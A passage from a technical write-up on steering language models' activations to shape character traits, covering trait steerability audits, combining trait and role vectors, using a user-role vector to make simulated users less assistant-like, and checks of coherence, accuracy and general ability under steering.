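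A gain of 10 points is enough to label a trait steerable, so the label can cover a trait that rises from 5 to 15 and is still barely visible. Averaging over layers can also make a very responsive trait look ordinary. In the layer test in *PERSONA*, for example, the carelessness vector produced scores of 3.6, 9.0, 15.6, 84.4 and 17.5 at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, compared with 2.8 without steering. The average gain is 23 points, but the gain at layer 20 is almost 82.

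The labels changed little when Zeng and colleagues varied the cutoff for the unsteered score between 65 and 75, but varying the required gain between 5 and 15 points relabelled up to ten traits per model. They didn't test random vectors, so some gains may come from disturbing the model rather than from the trait direction. gpt-oss-20b also judged the responses, including its own. Its scores followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on a third model, but the check covered only three traits.

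The best layer was most often 15 in gpt-oss-20b and 20 in Qwen3 8B, where 25 was the next most common. Each sweep to find it tried five layers and six strengths, which took 9.6 hours per trait for Qwen3 8B on one H100 graphics processor and 12.6 hours for gpt-oss-20b on one H200. Sweeping all 53 traits for Qwen3 8B would take about three weeks on a single H100.

The quick screen described earlier, based on the unsteered score and on refusals, avoids much of this work. With it, Zeng and colleagues could skip the sweep for 40% of traits in Qwen3 8B and 56% in gpt-oss-20b. They would have wrongly skipped only one steerable trait, optimism in gpt-oss-20b, which started at 76.0 and gained 10.3 points. The other errors were unnecessary sweeps of natural traits. The screen can't predict how well the remaining traits will respond, so those still need the sweep.

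### Adding directions together

A convincing character usually has more than one distinctive trait. To combine several, the experimenter gives each vector a weight and adds them:

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Steering then adds αv to the model's activations as usual. A negative weight suppresses a trait, so a character could be outgoing but not especially compassionate.

Vectors that partly overlap reinforce each other. Suppose the innkeeper is to be sarcastic and weary, both vectors have length 10, and their cosine similarity is 0.3. The projection of their sum on the sarcasm direction is 10 + 10 × 0.3 = 13, so adding weariness has also increased the push towards sarcasm. The whole step has length

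√(10² + 10² + 2 × 10 × 10 × 0.3) = √260 ≈ 16.1

which is 61% longer than either vector. If each vector alone was near the greatest strength that preserved coherence, the sum is probably too strong. With a cosine of −0.3, the projection would fall to 7, and the two traits would partly cancel.

Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3 8B, adding both vectors at full strength at layer 20. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its best score when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both lost more than 20 points. For example, if sarcasm and weariness each reached 80 alone, joint scores of 70 and 65 would be constructive, 78 and 40 dominant, and 45 and 40 destructive.

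| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

A third of the pairs with two steerable traits were destructive, and fewer than a third were constructive. The traits that most need a vector thus combine least reliably, which is a problem for anyone building a vivid character. When a pair included a natural trait, at least one of the two traits always survived, probably because the model shows the natural trait without steering.

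These numbers may exaggerate how badly traits combine. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length produces a step 41% longer than either alone, and both were already at the highest strength tested. Some destructive pairs might work at half strength. Others require contradictory behaviour, such as being humorous and somber in the same reply, or impolite and agreeable, and can fail however well the vectors are made.

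For the innkeeper, it makes sense to leave out vectors for natural traits and start with vectors for two steerable traits, each at roughly half the strength used when it is applied alone. The sweep should then score coherence and each trait separately, because an average of the two trait scores could hide that one trait has disappeared.

### Vectors for the Big Five

In *PERSONA*, presented at ICLR 2026, Feng, Zhao and colleagues built characters from the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. They used the persona-vector procedure to extract a vector for each end of each dimension, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. A judge then scored Qwen2.5 7B's responses at several strengths:

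| Trait | Strength −1 | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The pattern resembles the one in Zeng and colleagues' audit. Dependability was already near its maximum and could only fall, while self-interest barely rose. Nervousness and outgoingness responded strongly. Solitude, though harmless, responded only moderately, perhaps because a model answering a question can't easily withdraw from company. Judges from three companies gave nearly the same scores in a repeat of the test, so a quirk of one judge probably doesn't explain the results.

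Feng and colleagues tested whether traits combine independently by keeping the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varying the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. But these two traits are easy to combine. Compassion scored 90.8 without steering, which makes it a natural trait by Zeng and colleagues' cutoff, and none of their pairs with a natural trait was destructive. Nervousness and carelessness, whose vectors overlap in *PERSONA*, would be a harder test.

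Steered models also responded to scenarios adapted from a 44-item personality questionnaire. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. These effects were as expected, at least for the combinations tested.

On PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait, the vectors gave Llama 3 8B an average score of 9.60, compared with 9.43 for the best prompt and 9.61 for fine-tuning. Each score adds together the results for the two ends of a trait, and several methods scored so near the maximum that there was little room to separate them. Almost all of the vectors' advantage over the best prompt came from openness (9.81 against 9.21) and neuroticism (9.79 against 9.54). On the other three traits, the vectors and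 the best prompt differed by at most 0.02. Like Bas and Novak's result for personality traits, this suggests that steering can match a good prompt and sometimes slightly exceed it.

A character's mood should also change with events, but a fixed vector stays the same. In Feng and colleagues' dynamic version, the model predicts an adjustment from −2 to 2 for each of the five dimensions before each reply, based on the character description and the latest message. The method drops adjustments of 0.5 or less in size, multiplies the others by their vectors, and adds the sum while the model writes the reply. In tests on 100 dialogues of eight scenarios each, a judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73.2% to 90.8% of comparisons, depending on the model.

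In one scenario, the model played Marcus Johnson, an overwhelmed food-truck owner whom a trade association invites to join. The unsteered Marcus thanked the association and calmly explained that he was busy. The steered Marcus began "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complained about his generator and a health inspector. He sounds more like an overwhelmed owner, though he calls the association "those guys" while apparently talking to its representative. The steered replies had a much smaller advantage in depth and relevance, with win rates ranging from 48.0% to 61.4% across the six models and falling just below 50% for two of them.

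The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the vectors. The extra step has the model predict Marcus's mood before it replies, which might help even without steering. One could test this by stating the predicted mood in the prompt instead of steering. The prompt also supplied Marcus's name, job and history, so the experiment shows that trait vectors can adjust a character's manner, but it does not show that five numbers can create a character on their own.

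### Merging whole roles

Pai and colleagues combined vectors for whole roles instead of traits to make a model's ideas more original. The roles included a creative professional and an environmentalist. The negative responses came from prompts like "You are a helpful assistant", so each vector also pointed away from the assistant. They averaged the role vectors and added the result at layer 20 with a strength of 2.

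Averaging the role vectors controls the size of the step but weakens each role as the number of roles grows. If the vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a strength of 2 gives each role an effective strength of 1 when there are two roles and 0.5 when there are four. This may help explain why originality improved when Pai and colleagues increased the number of roles from one to three, but didn't improve significantly further with up to seven. The choice of roles also mattered, since every combination that included the creative professional did well.

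The study tested three small models on tasks such as inventing uses for a mug or listing square things. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers' originality out of 5. The comparison most relevant to character work is with the same model prompted to answer as an environmentalist, a creative professional and a futurist.

| Task | Model | Prompt with three roles | Merged vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | Qwen2.5 7B | 4.07 | 4.71 |
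| Uses for an object | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.05 | 4.38 |
| Listing examples | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.47 | 4.57 |
| Listing examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.10 | 4.53 |
| Listing examples | Gemma 3 4B | 4.83 | 4.96 |

The merged vector's answers were not consistently more detailed. Eleven volunteers also found the steered answers more original than those from an ordinary prompt or from a discussion among several models. But they rated only three samples per task, and Pai and colleagues didn't ask them to rate answers from the three-role prompt, so the comparison with that prompt, which is the most relevant one, depends on the model judge.

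On the hospital question, steering with the environmentalist vector alone produced a proposal for community gardens, while the merged vector produced "Fractal Forests", with short-lived gardens growing in glass domes and iridescent mosaics. The merged answer keeps the environmentalist's subject but uses the creative professional's language. It is unclear whether a patient would prefer it to a community garden. The language also resembles the mystical prose that Lu and colleagues got by steering models far from the assistant, which would make sense if these vectors also push the model away from the assistant. A judge asked to reward unconventional answers may score this style highly whether or not the idea is new.

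Pai and colleagues also found that steering increased the activations' projections on both role vectors, while prompting for both roles increased only the creative one. This is weaker support for merging than it appears, because adding a vector that contains both roles will increase both projections at that layer almost by definition. The generated text is better evidence. Model judges divided 100 points among the roles each response expressed, and they gave the merged vector's responses more points for creativity than for environmentalism. Equal weights in the average didn't produce an equal blend, so an experimenter who wants one would have to adjust the weights by reading and scoring the output.

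### Whether steering restores a base model's range

The evidence so far concerns particular traits and characters. It doesn't show whether steering can restore the breadth of the base model to a tuned model. Tuning seems to reduce that breadth. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger tuned models are less diverse than smaller ones in the meaning of what they write, but that this is not true of base models. Tuning on more examples reduced diversity further. The paper proposes a different training method as a remedy, rather than steering.

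Tuning may also make a model respond less to descriptions of a character. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds that stronger tuning further reduces how far text in the prompt can shift a model's responses. It also cites earlier work in which prompts shifted released tuned models less than their base versions across a wide set of tasks. Vectors might recover part of any such loss, but the loss alone doesn't show that they can.

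No published study appears to have directly measured whether steering restores a tuned model's range by comparing the steered model with its own base model on the variety of characters or the diversity of their text. The closest experiments address other questions. Lu and colleagues steered base models to learn what the Assistant Axis represented before tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* shows that vectors from a base model still work after tuning, but it tracks one trait at a time. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) is closer to the question because it applies steering to the diversity of generated text, but a model can give varied answers as the same character.

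A count of how often a model stops being the assistant wouldn't settle the matter. One way to measure variety is to sort many responses by type of speaker and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of responses from speaker type i. Entropy is 0 when every response has the same type of speaker, and it is highest when all types are equally common. The percentages below are invented:

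| Model | Assistant | Ordinary human | Fictional creature | Mystic | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 |
| Tuned | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Tuned and steered | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0.29 |

Strong steering along the Assistant Axis could make a model leave the assistant character almost completely yet become less varied than before, given how alike Lu and colleagues' published samples were.

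The steering formula gives another reason to doubt that one fixed vector would restore variety. Adding the same αv to a set of activations moves their average but leaves the distances between them unchanged, though later layers might still turn those differences into more varied text. Using many vectors is more promising. An experimenter could choose a different role vector for each conversation, or randomly vary the weights on several trait vectors, and get a range of characters even if each vector leads to only one.

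A direct test would give the base model, the tuned model and the steered model the same openings, sample many continuations from each, and compare the entropy of the distribution of speakers. It would need a minimum coherence score, because gibberish can also raise the entropy. It should also include the tuned model with a different character description in each prompt, because that might produce the same variety without access to activations.

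## A worked case of making the model speak as the user

Developers often test a customer-service agent by having a second language model play the customer. This is a hard role for a tuned model because it was trained to write the assistant's side of the conversation. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for the user role and steered with it. They tested how the vector affected writing style, the decision to leave a conversation and similarity to human records, both with and without a detailed character in the prompt.

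### Why simulated users make tests too easy

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 airline and retail tasks with an agent, then had 31 models play the customer in the same tasks. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers also gave more details at once and pushed back less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

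Testing with simulated users can overstate or understate an agent's success with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) grouped retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated user. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, where it always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.

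Researchers call a simulated user's tendency to act like an assistant "assistant bias". Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, set up conversations in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant, unsure, asks the user for the answer. Someone who needed help wouldn't supply the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, did so in about 61% of 2,000 conversations. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that simulators behaved much like real customers who went on to buy something, but kept talking where non-buyers would have stalled or gone silent. It suggests that tuning data contain almost no examples of people losing interest. *TRACER* (2026) lists excessive cooperation and giving too much information among the reasons simulated users seem non-human.

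One remedy is to train a model to write users' messages, though steering would avoid the training run. Naous and colleagues trained a base model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real conversations. GPT-4o solved 57.4% of maths and coding tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. UserLM-8b often added requirements that weren't in its instructions, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a better estimate of how GPT-4o performs with real users. Zhou and colleagues gave UserLM-8b 62.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, compared with 76.0 for the best prompted model. A newer trained simulator, *MIMESIS* (2026), may be more useful. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 in tests with nine unfamiliar user models, but they weren't tested with people.

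### Extracting the user direction

Jeong and colleagues began with a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They had GPT 5 Mini sort a sample of 100,000 into 24 types, such as programming, translation and small talk, then drew 30 conversations of each type, 720 in total. Without this balancing, three types would have made up 41% of the data.

To get contrast data, Jeong and colleagues showed Qwen 3.5 9B a whole dialogue and told it to write a one-paragraph reflection from the user's perspective, then another from the assistant's. They worded the instruction in three ways, which gave six reflections per dialogue. The users' and assistants' own messages would have made poor contrast data because users ask and assistants answer, so the two sets would also differ in length and layout. A tuned model may also process both as the assistant. In one dialogue, someone wants a message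 congratulating a graduate. The user's reflection is about why it matters to recognise hard work, and the assistant's is about how the user's second request showed that they needed a concrete text. GPT 5 Mini judged how well each reflection represented its role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't represent it at all.

Both reflections are about the same dialogue, so the topic's effect on the activations cancels in the difference of means, as the effect of the food talk did in the sarcastic innkeeper example. But if the user's reflections tend to focus on feelings and the assistant's on method, the vector will also contain that difference.

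The researchers recorded each activation at the first token of the reflection. Both reflections on the graduate begin with the word "Reflecting", so at that point the two inputs differ only in the role named in the prompt. The vector may therefore represent the instruction to be a user more than the way the model behaves as one. The judge's check is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers the full paragraph while the activation comes only from the first token.

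### Choosing the layer and strength

To steer, Jeong and colleagues scaled each step to the activation it changed:

h' = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

With α = 0.3, the step is 30% as long as the activation at that token, whichever layer is used. The researchers applied the step at one layer, to both prompt and response tokens.

The researchers chose the layer by having the model write requests for 100 goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, without telling it to write as a user. GPT 5 Mini scored each request from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and information pacing, which is high when the writer holds details back. Averaged over all layers, steering at α = 0.3 raised the mean score only from 1.51 to 2.01. Steering at layers 11 to 13 raised it by about 2 points, more than a prompt asking for a humanlike message did. The effect had largely disappeared by layer 19. The table shows the results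 at layer 11, which they used for the rest of the study.

| Steering at layer 11 | Brevity | Informality | Information pacing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the user, α = 0.3 | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Towards the assistant, α = 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Given the furniture goal, the unsteered model generated a request for help in one long sentence that already listed the steps. Steering towards the user produced a message that began, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture," followed by a polite request for guidance. Steering towards the assistant produced a paragraph of instructions on checking the parts and tightening the fasteners.

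The score of 3.76 is probably a little high, since other runs at the same setting scored between 3.39 and 3.42. The informality score is the least certain. In a sample that people also rated, GPT 5 Mini gave informality 1.50 at α = 0.3, far below the 3.66 in the table. The human raters gave higher scores, and their overall ratings rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 with it, so people can see the improvement, at least in single messages. Some of the improvement may come from copying, because the steered messages repeated more of the goal's wording as steering increased. Their overlap with the goal, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.295 at α = 0.1 to 0.625 at α = 0.3.

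These settings don't transfer directly to other models. In Llama 3.1 8B the strongest effects came from layers 1 to 10, and in Granite 3.3 8B from around layer 12 and layers 19 to 23. Both models sometimes produced repeated or meaningless words at α = 0.3.

The user vector points away from many assistant-like traits. Jeong and colleagues extracted directions for 20 of these traits, and most had a negative cosine similarity with the vector, especially accommodating, rational and cooperative. The similarities were modest, and a few traits, including patient and deferential, had a positive similarity. The comparison didn't include the Assistant Axis, so it's unclear how much of the vector is specific to users and how much would steer the model towards non-assistant characters in general.

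### Deciding when to leave

A realistic user sometimes gives up. To test for this, Jeong and colleagues took 735 real dialogues of eight turns each and had Qwen choose, after every assistant reply, whether the user would continue or leave. Some of the dialogues had ended because the user got what they wanted, and the rest had ended after a failure such as a refusal, an invented fact or a misunderstanding.

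| Strength | Predicted to leave | Exact turn correct | Leaves, satisfied users | Leaves, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 4.4% | 27.0% | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 52.2% | 5.4% | 34.0% | 55.0% |
| 0.2 | 55.8% | 5.9% | 41.0% | 58.2% |
| 0.3 | 66.8% | 4.4% | 56.0% | 68.5% |

Steering made the model much more likely to leave but hardly improved its timing. Every real user stayed for all eight turns, so nearly all of the predicted departures were too early. At α = 0.3, the model left after the first turn in about 15% of dialogues. It also became worse at telling the two kinds of ending apart, as the gap between them fell from almost 25 percentage points without steering to half that at α = 0.3.

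This is what one would expect from adding the same vector throughout, which makes every customer more impatient, including those who are getting good service. If simulators go wrong mainly with customers who lose interest, as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* suggests, the correction should depend on how the conversation is going. Jeong and colleagues suggest varying the steering strength with the state of the conversation, which might work better, but they didn't test it.

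### Comparing whole conversations with human records

For longer conversations, the researchers used *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes 450 conversations between people and AI maths tutors. The people wrote an average of 15.5 words per message, whereas GPT-4o wrote 87.6 when told only to act as a student. A model judge compares each simulated conversation with the human one on the same problem and scores their similarity in writing and interaction from 1 to 5. The writing score covers features like spelling and sentence complexity, and the interaction score covers behaviour such as asking for guidance or handling errors.

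Jeong and colleagues steered Qwen with a basic prompt and also tried richer prompts without steering. In the richer conditions, the model reasoned before each message, and the prompt gave the length of the real student's messages, a profile of the student, or both.

| Condition | Writing | Interaction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 2.10 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| Basic prompt, α = 0.3 | 2.33 | 3.13 | 2.73 |
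| Reasoning and message length | 2.53 | 3.23 | 2.88 |
| Reasoning and profile | 3.26 | 3.61 | 3.43 |
| Reasoning, profile and message length | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.50 |

Steering raised the overall score by 0.12, all of it from writing style. This gain is larger than the variation between runs of the judge, but reasoning and a note about message length raised the score by more than twice as much. The full prompt raised it by 0.89, but it had an advantage because its profile came from the same human conversation that the judge used for comparison. Someone simulating a new student without such a record would have to invent the profile.

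The interaction score stayed flat because steering corrected one behaviour while making others worse. GPT 5 Mini labelled four behaviours in the students' messages:

| Share of messages with | Human students | Unsteered | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 40.5% | 45.7% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 14.8% | 16.8% | 24.7% |
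| Clarification questions | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.6% | 77.3% | 73.2% |

The unsteered model misunderstood the tutor much less often than people did, and steering brought the rate close to the human one. But the model already expressed too much doubt and made slightly too many mistakes, and steering increased both. At every steering strength, it asked twice as many questions as people did. No single value of α could correct all four behaviors, because their initial errors differed and they responded differently to the vector. Jeong and colleagues report an average exaggeration of 17.9 percentage points at α = 0.3, but about half of that comes from the questions, which were just as excessive without steering.

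### When the prompt already describes someone

Jeong and colleagues combined the vector, which represents users in general, with profiles of individual students. Each profile described either how the student wrote or how the student interacted with the tutor.

| Strength | Writing profile: writing | Writing profile: interaction | Interaction profile: writing | Interaction profile: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
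| 0 | 3.43 | 3.55 | 2.89 | 3.49 |
| 0.1 | 3.40 | 3.48 | 3.01 | 3.47 |
| 0.2 | 3.27 | 3.38 | 3.02 | 3.41 |
| 0.3 | 3.13 | 3.28 | 2.83 | 3.10 |

With a writing profile, every increase in steering strength reduced the similarity to the real student, and the overall score fell from 3.49 to 3.20. With an interaction profile, which left the student's writing style unspecified, gentle steering improved the writing and slightly weakened the interaction. The overall score rose from 3.19 to 3.24 at α = 0.1, then fell to 2.97 at α = 0.3. The general direction seems to help with traits the prompt leaves out and to interfere with those it specifies.

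A second test compared conversations at the four steering strengths by how clearly they showed each feature of the assigned profile. With writing profiles, the unsteered conversation was the clearest in 34.7% of comparisons, and the one at α = 0.3 was the least clear in 38.4% (chance would give 25% for each). The results for interaction profiles were nearly the same. Punctuation, filler words and engagement with the problem-solving process lost the most clarity. But sentence complexity became slightly clearer with steering, perhaps because many real students write short, simple sentences anyway.

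The loss probably arises in the later layers, which may produce typical user behaviour when the "user" signal is strong, regardless of what else the prompt has added to the activation.

The same thing could happen to a fictional character. If a prompt describes an elderly innkeeper who speaks in long, formal sentences and never admits to being unsure, steering with the user vector would probably make him sound less like an assistant, but also curt and hesitant. Other general directions away from the assistant carry a similar risk, since each also adds the manner of the speakers it was built from. When the prompt describes a particular character, it makes sense to start without steering, add a little, such as α = 0.1, only if the character still sounds like an assistant, and score the character's traits separately from how human the text sounds. Jeong and colleagues suggest finding narrower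 directions for specific behaviours within the general one.

### Using the direction as a gauge

Researchers can also use the vector to measure a conversation without changing it. Jeong and colleagues took 3,150 unsteered conversations from seven prompt conditions and, for each, averaged the projections of the simulated student's tokens on the user direction at layer 11. This average correlated with overall similarity to the human records at r = 0.43, or 0.31 after they controlled for response length. The correlation was 0.52 for writing style but only 0.20 for interaction style.

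A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in similarity, which is too little to confirm that any one conversation is realistic. The projection may be good enough for choosing which of several thousand conversations to read first, and it takes far less compute than a call to a model judge. In 95 longer simulated dialogues, the projection declined over successive turns, so a developer could also use it to look for where a simulated user starts turning back into an assistant.

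The gauge is less suitable for comparing prompts. In the longer dialogues, the average projection was −1.69 when the prompt gave only the user's goal and −1.80 when it also described how the user wrote. The more specific prompt may have scored lower because a particular person's style differs from that of users in general. A developer who selected prompts by their projection could end up with the blandest character.

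Most of the evidence comes from one model with 9 billion parameters, from maths tutoring and general chat, and from model judges. Human raters saw only single requests. The study also didn't test whether steering makes simulators better at evaluating agents, which was the original problem. Dou and colleagues did measure this for prompts, and found that adding profiles raised the correlation between simulator-based and human ratings of maths tutors from 0.61 to 0.77. A comparable test of steering would check whether steering the simulated customer brings an agent's success rate closer to its rate with people.

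## Checking what steering damages

A steered model can pass its trait test while losing something the test doesn't measure. The sarcastic innkeeper may get facts wrong, tell every guest the same joke, or change his name halfway through a conversation. The checks in the table are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so a setting that produces gibberish fails before anyone spends time on long conversations. A character far from the assistant needs a separate test for harmful answers.

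Each check should use the prompts, strength and sampling temperature planned for real use. It should compare the model with the character prompt alone, with the prompt and the vector, and with the prompt and a random vector of the same length. If the random vector does as much damage as the real one, the step is probably too long, whatever its direction. The table lists an additional control for each check.

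| Check | Measure | Additional control | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Judge's score from 0 to 100, including the lowest scores | Human ratings of a sample | Rambling, repeated words, text in capitals, a switch of language |
| Relevance | Judge's score for how well the answer addresses the question | The same answer scored against a different question | Fluent text in character about something else |
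| Factual accuracy | Share of correct answers to questions with known answers | Questions the character has no reason to lie about | Invented evidence, or errors the unsteered model doesn't make |
| General ability | Benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following | Steering on the tokens that produce the answer | A drop larger than sampling error |
| Variety | Similarity or entropy across 20 or more responses to one prompt | The same sampling temperature | The same phrases, names or choices in most responses |
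| Consistency over turns | Trait score and answers to repeated questions at several points | The same scripted user messages without steering | A changed biography, a return to the assistant, or growing exaggeration |
| Words and actions | Score for what the character says, and a count of what it chooses | A task whose choices a program can read | Talk that changes while choices don't, or that moves the other way |

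### Coherence

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, measured how coherence falls as steering gets stronger. They used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models in Anthropic's persona-vector study, and steered at the layers Anthropic had found most effective. The table gives scores for three of their example responses, with trait expression first and coherence second in each cell. In all three, the prompt already asked Qwen for the trait, and the vector pushed further in the same direction.

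| Strength | Humorous advice on recycling | Passionate post about a bookshop | Resigned advice on a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 / 78 | 93 / 94 | 54 / 90 |
| 1 | 91 / 46 | 98 / 92 | 89 / 71 |
| 1.5 | 87 / 11 | 99 / 85 | 90 / 59 |
| 2 | 69 / 2 | 96 / 48 | 95 / 53 |
| 2.5 | 56 / 0 | 73 / 19 | 96 / 37 |

The prompt alone had already made the humorous response funny. Steering at a strength of 1 raised its humour score by 3 points but lowered its coherence score by 33, and by 2.5 the response was little more than the word "like". The resigned response is more misleading, because its trait score kept rising as the text became incoherent. An experimenter who looked only at trait expression would have chosen the worst setting. Coherence scores averaged over many strengths, like those in Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviours, don't show the strength at which coherence starts to decline.

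Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they steered towards an extreme character than towards neutral behaviour, across all six traits and both models. A strength that safely suppresses a trait may therefore be too high for producing it, so each needs its own sweep of strengths.

### Why a long step breaks the text

In Sun and Zhang (2026), *Persona Vectors in Games*, strong steering made Qwen2.5 7B write grandiose prose, give less varied responses, and occasionally switch between English and Chinese. Sun and Zhang attribute these effects to activations moving outside the range that occurred in training. They didn't test how that produces each effect, but the way models process activations suggests an explanation.

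Models like Qwen and Llama rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so adding a long vector shrinks everything else. Suppose an activation has length 100 and is perpendicular to the steering direction. After adding a steering vector of length 20, the original content enters the next layer at 100/√(100² + 20²), or 98%, of its usual strength. With a vector of length 200 this falls to 45%, and with 500 to 20%. That content includes the user's question, the grammar of the current sentence and the language of the conversation.

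Steering could cause repetition because it adds the same vector at every token. As the vector outweighs the content that differs between tokens, the later layers receive similar inputs each time and make similar words more likely. Each repeated word then joins the context, which makes another repetition more likely.

Exaggeration could come from the way the model turns scores into probabilities. If each unit of steering strength raises the score of "magnificent" by 1 more than the score of "good", each unit also multiplies the odds of "magnificent" over "good" by e, about 2.7. A strength of 3 multiplies the odds by e³, about 20, and a strength of 5 multiplies them by about 148, so a mild preference for strong words becomes near certainty.

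The switch to Chinese may have a similar cause. In a bilingual model, a vector for altruism probably favours generous words in both languages, and the context normally keeps the model in English. When the vector shrinks the signal from the context, the Chinese words become more likely.

### Relevance and factual accuracy

Text can be fluent and in character but off topic. At a strength of 1, Qwen's advice on recycling digressed to Bruce Willis and Robert Downey Jr. and scored 91 for humour. A judge needs to see the question to catch this. Scoring the same answer against an unrelated question tests whether the judge's score depends on relevance. If it does, the score should drop sharply.

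A coherence score doesn't measure accuracy either. Izawa and colleagues gave their judges the same instructions as Sun and Zhang did, and these allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent. But the instructions also reserve 100 for answers without hallucinations, so a judge could reasonably lower the score for an invented fact or ignore it.

*Persona Matters* (April 2026) tested answer quality directly, with ten school exam questions in science and English. Three models answered each question ten times while steered towards or away from each of seven traits. GPT-5.2 marked the answers using the exam's criteria, and the study converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

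| Model | Most damaging direction | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Humorous | −0.420 |
| Qwen3 32B | Making up facts | −0.063 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Malicious | −0.443 |

None of the changes in Qwen3 32B was statistically significant. In Qwen3 4B, steering away from each of the seven traits also lowered marks, and steering towards being serious or factual was among the most damaging. A factual manner should not lower exam marks, so the steering itself was probably disturbing the model. Testing a random vector would have helped to confirm this. The damaged answers contained fabricated evidence, internal contradictions and fragments of the model's planning.

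Steering affected open-ended questions most. The average change was 0.261 on English questions and 0.070 on science questions in Qwen3 4B, and 0.105 and 0.010 in Qwen3 32B. Questions on interpreting literature were especially sensitive, while a question on how substances cross cell membranes was almost unaffected. A quiz on capital cities would therefore miss much of the damage. A better test for the innkeeper character would give the model a page of village history, ask it to argue from the page who was to blame for the flood, and check its evidence against the text.

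### General ability

Anthropic's persona-vector study checked general ability with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. The researchers fine-tuned models on data that gave them unwanted traits, then subtracted the matching persona vectors during generation. This reduced the traits but could also lower the MMLU score, which Anthropic describes as making the model less intelligent. They also tried adding the vector during fine-tuning, so that fitting the data required less change in the weights towards the trait. That prevented much of the change in character with little or no loss on MMLU. However, this method is for keeping a trait out of a model, and steering towards a character during generation may not preserve MMLU scores as well.

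A steered model can lose coherence with little change in its MMLU score. When Izawa and colleagues steered the original models, without the fine-tuning on flawed data, the score stayed within 0.5% of its unsteered value for every trait except making up facts, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell modestly, but only after coherence had failed. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the unsteered model, didn't track coherence reliably in Qwen.

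A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which is too short to show rambling or repetition. The model also computes the first token of its answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, so steering that begins only with the response does not affect that first token. A benchmark run should therefore steer the last prompt token as well, and include some tasks with longer answers.

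### Variety and long conversations

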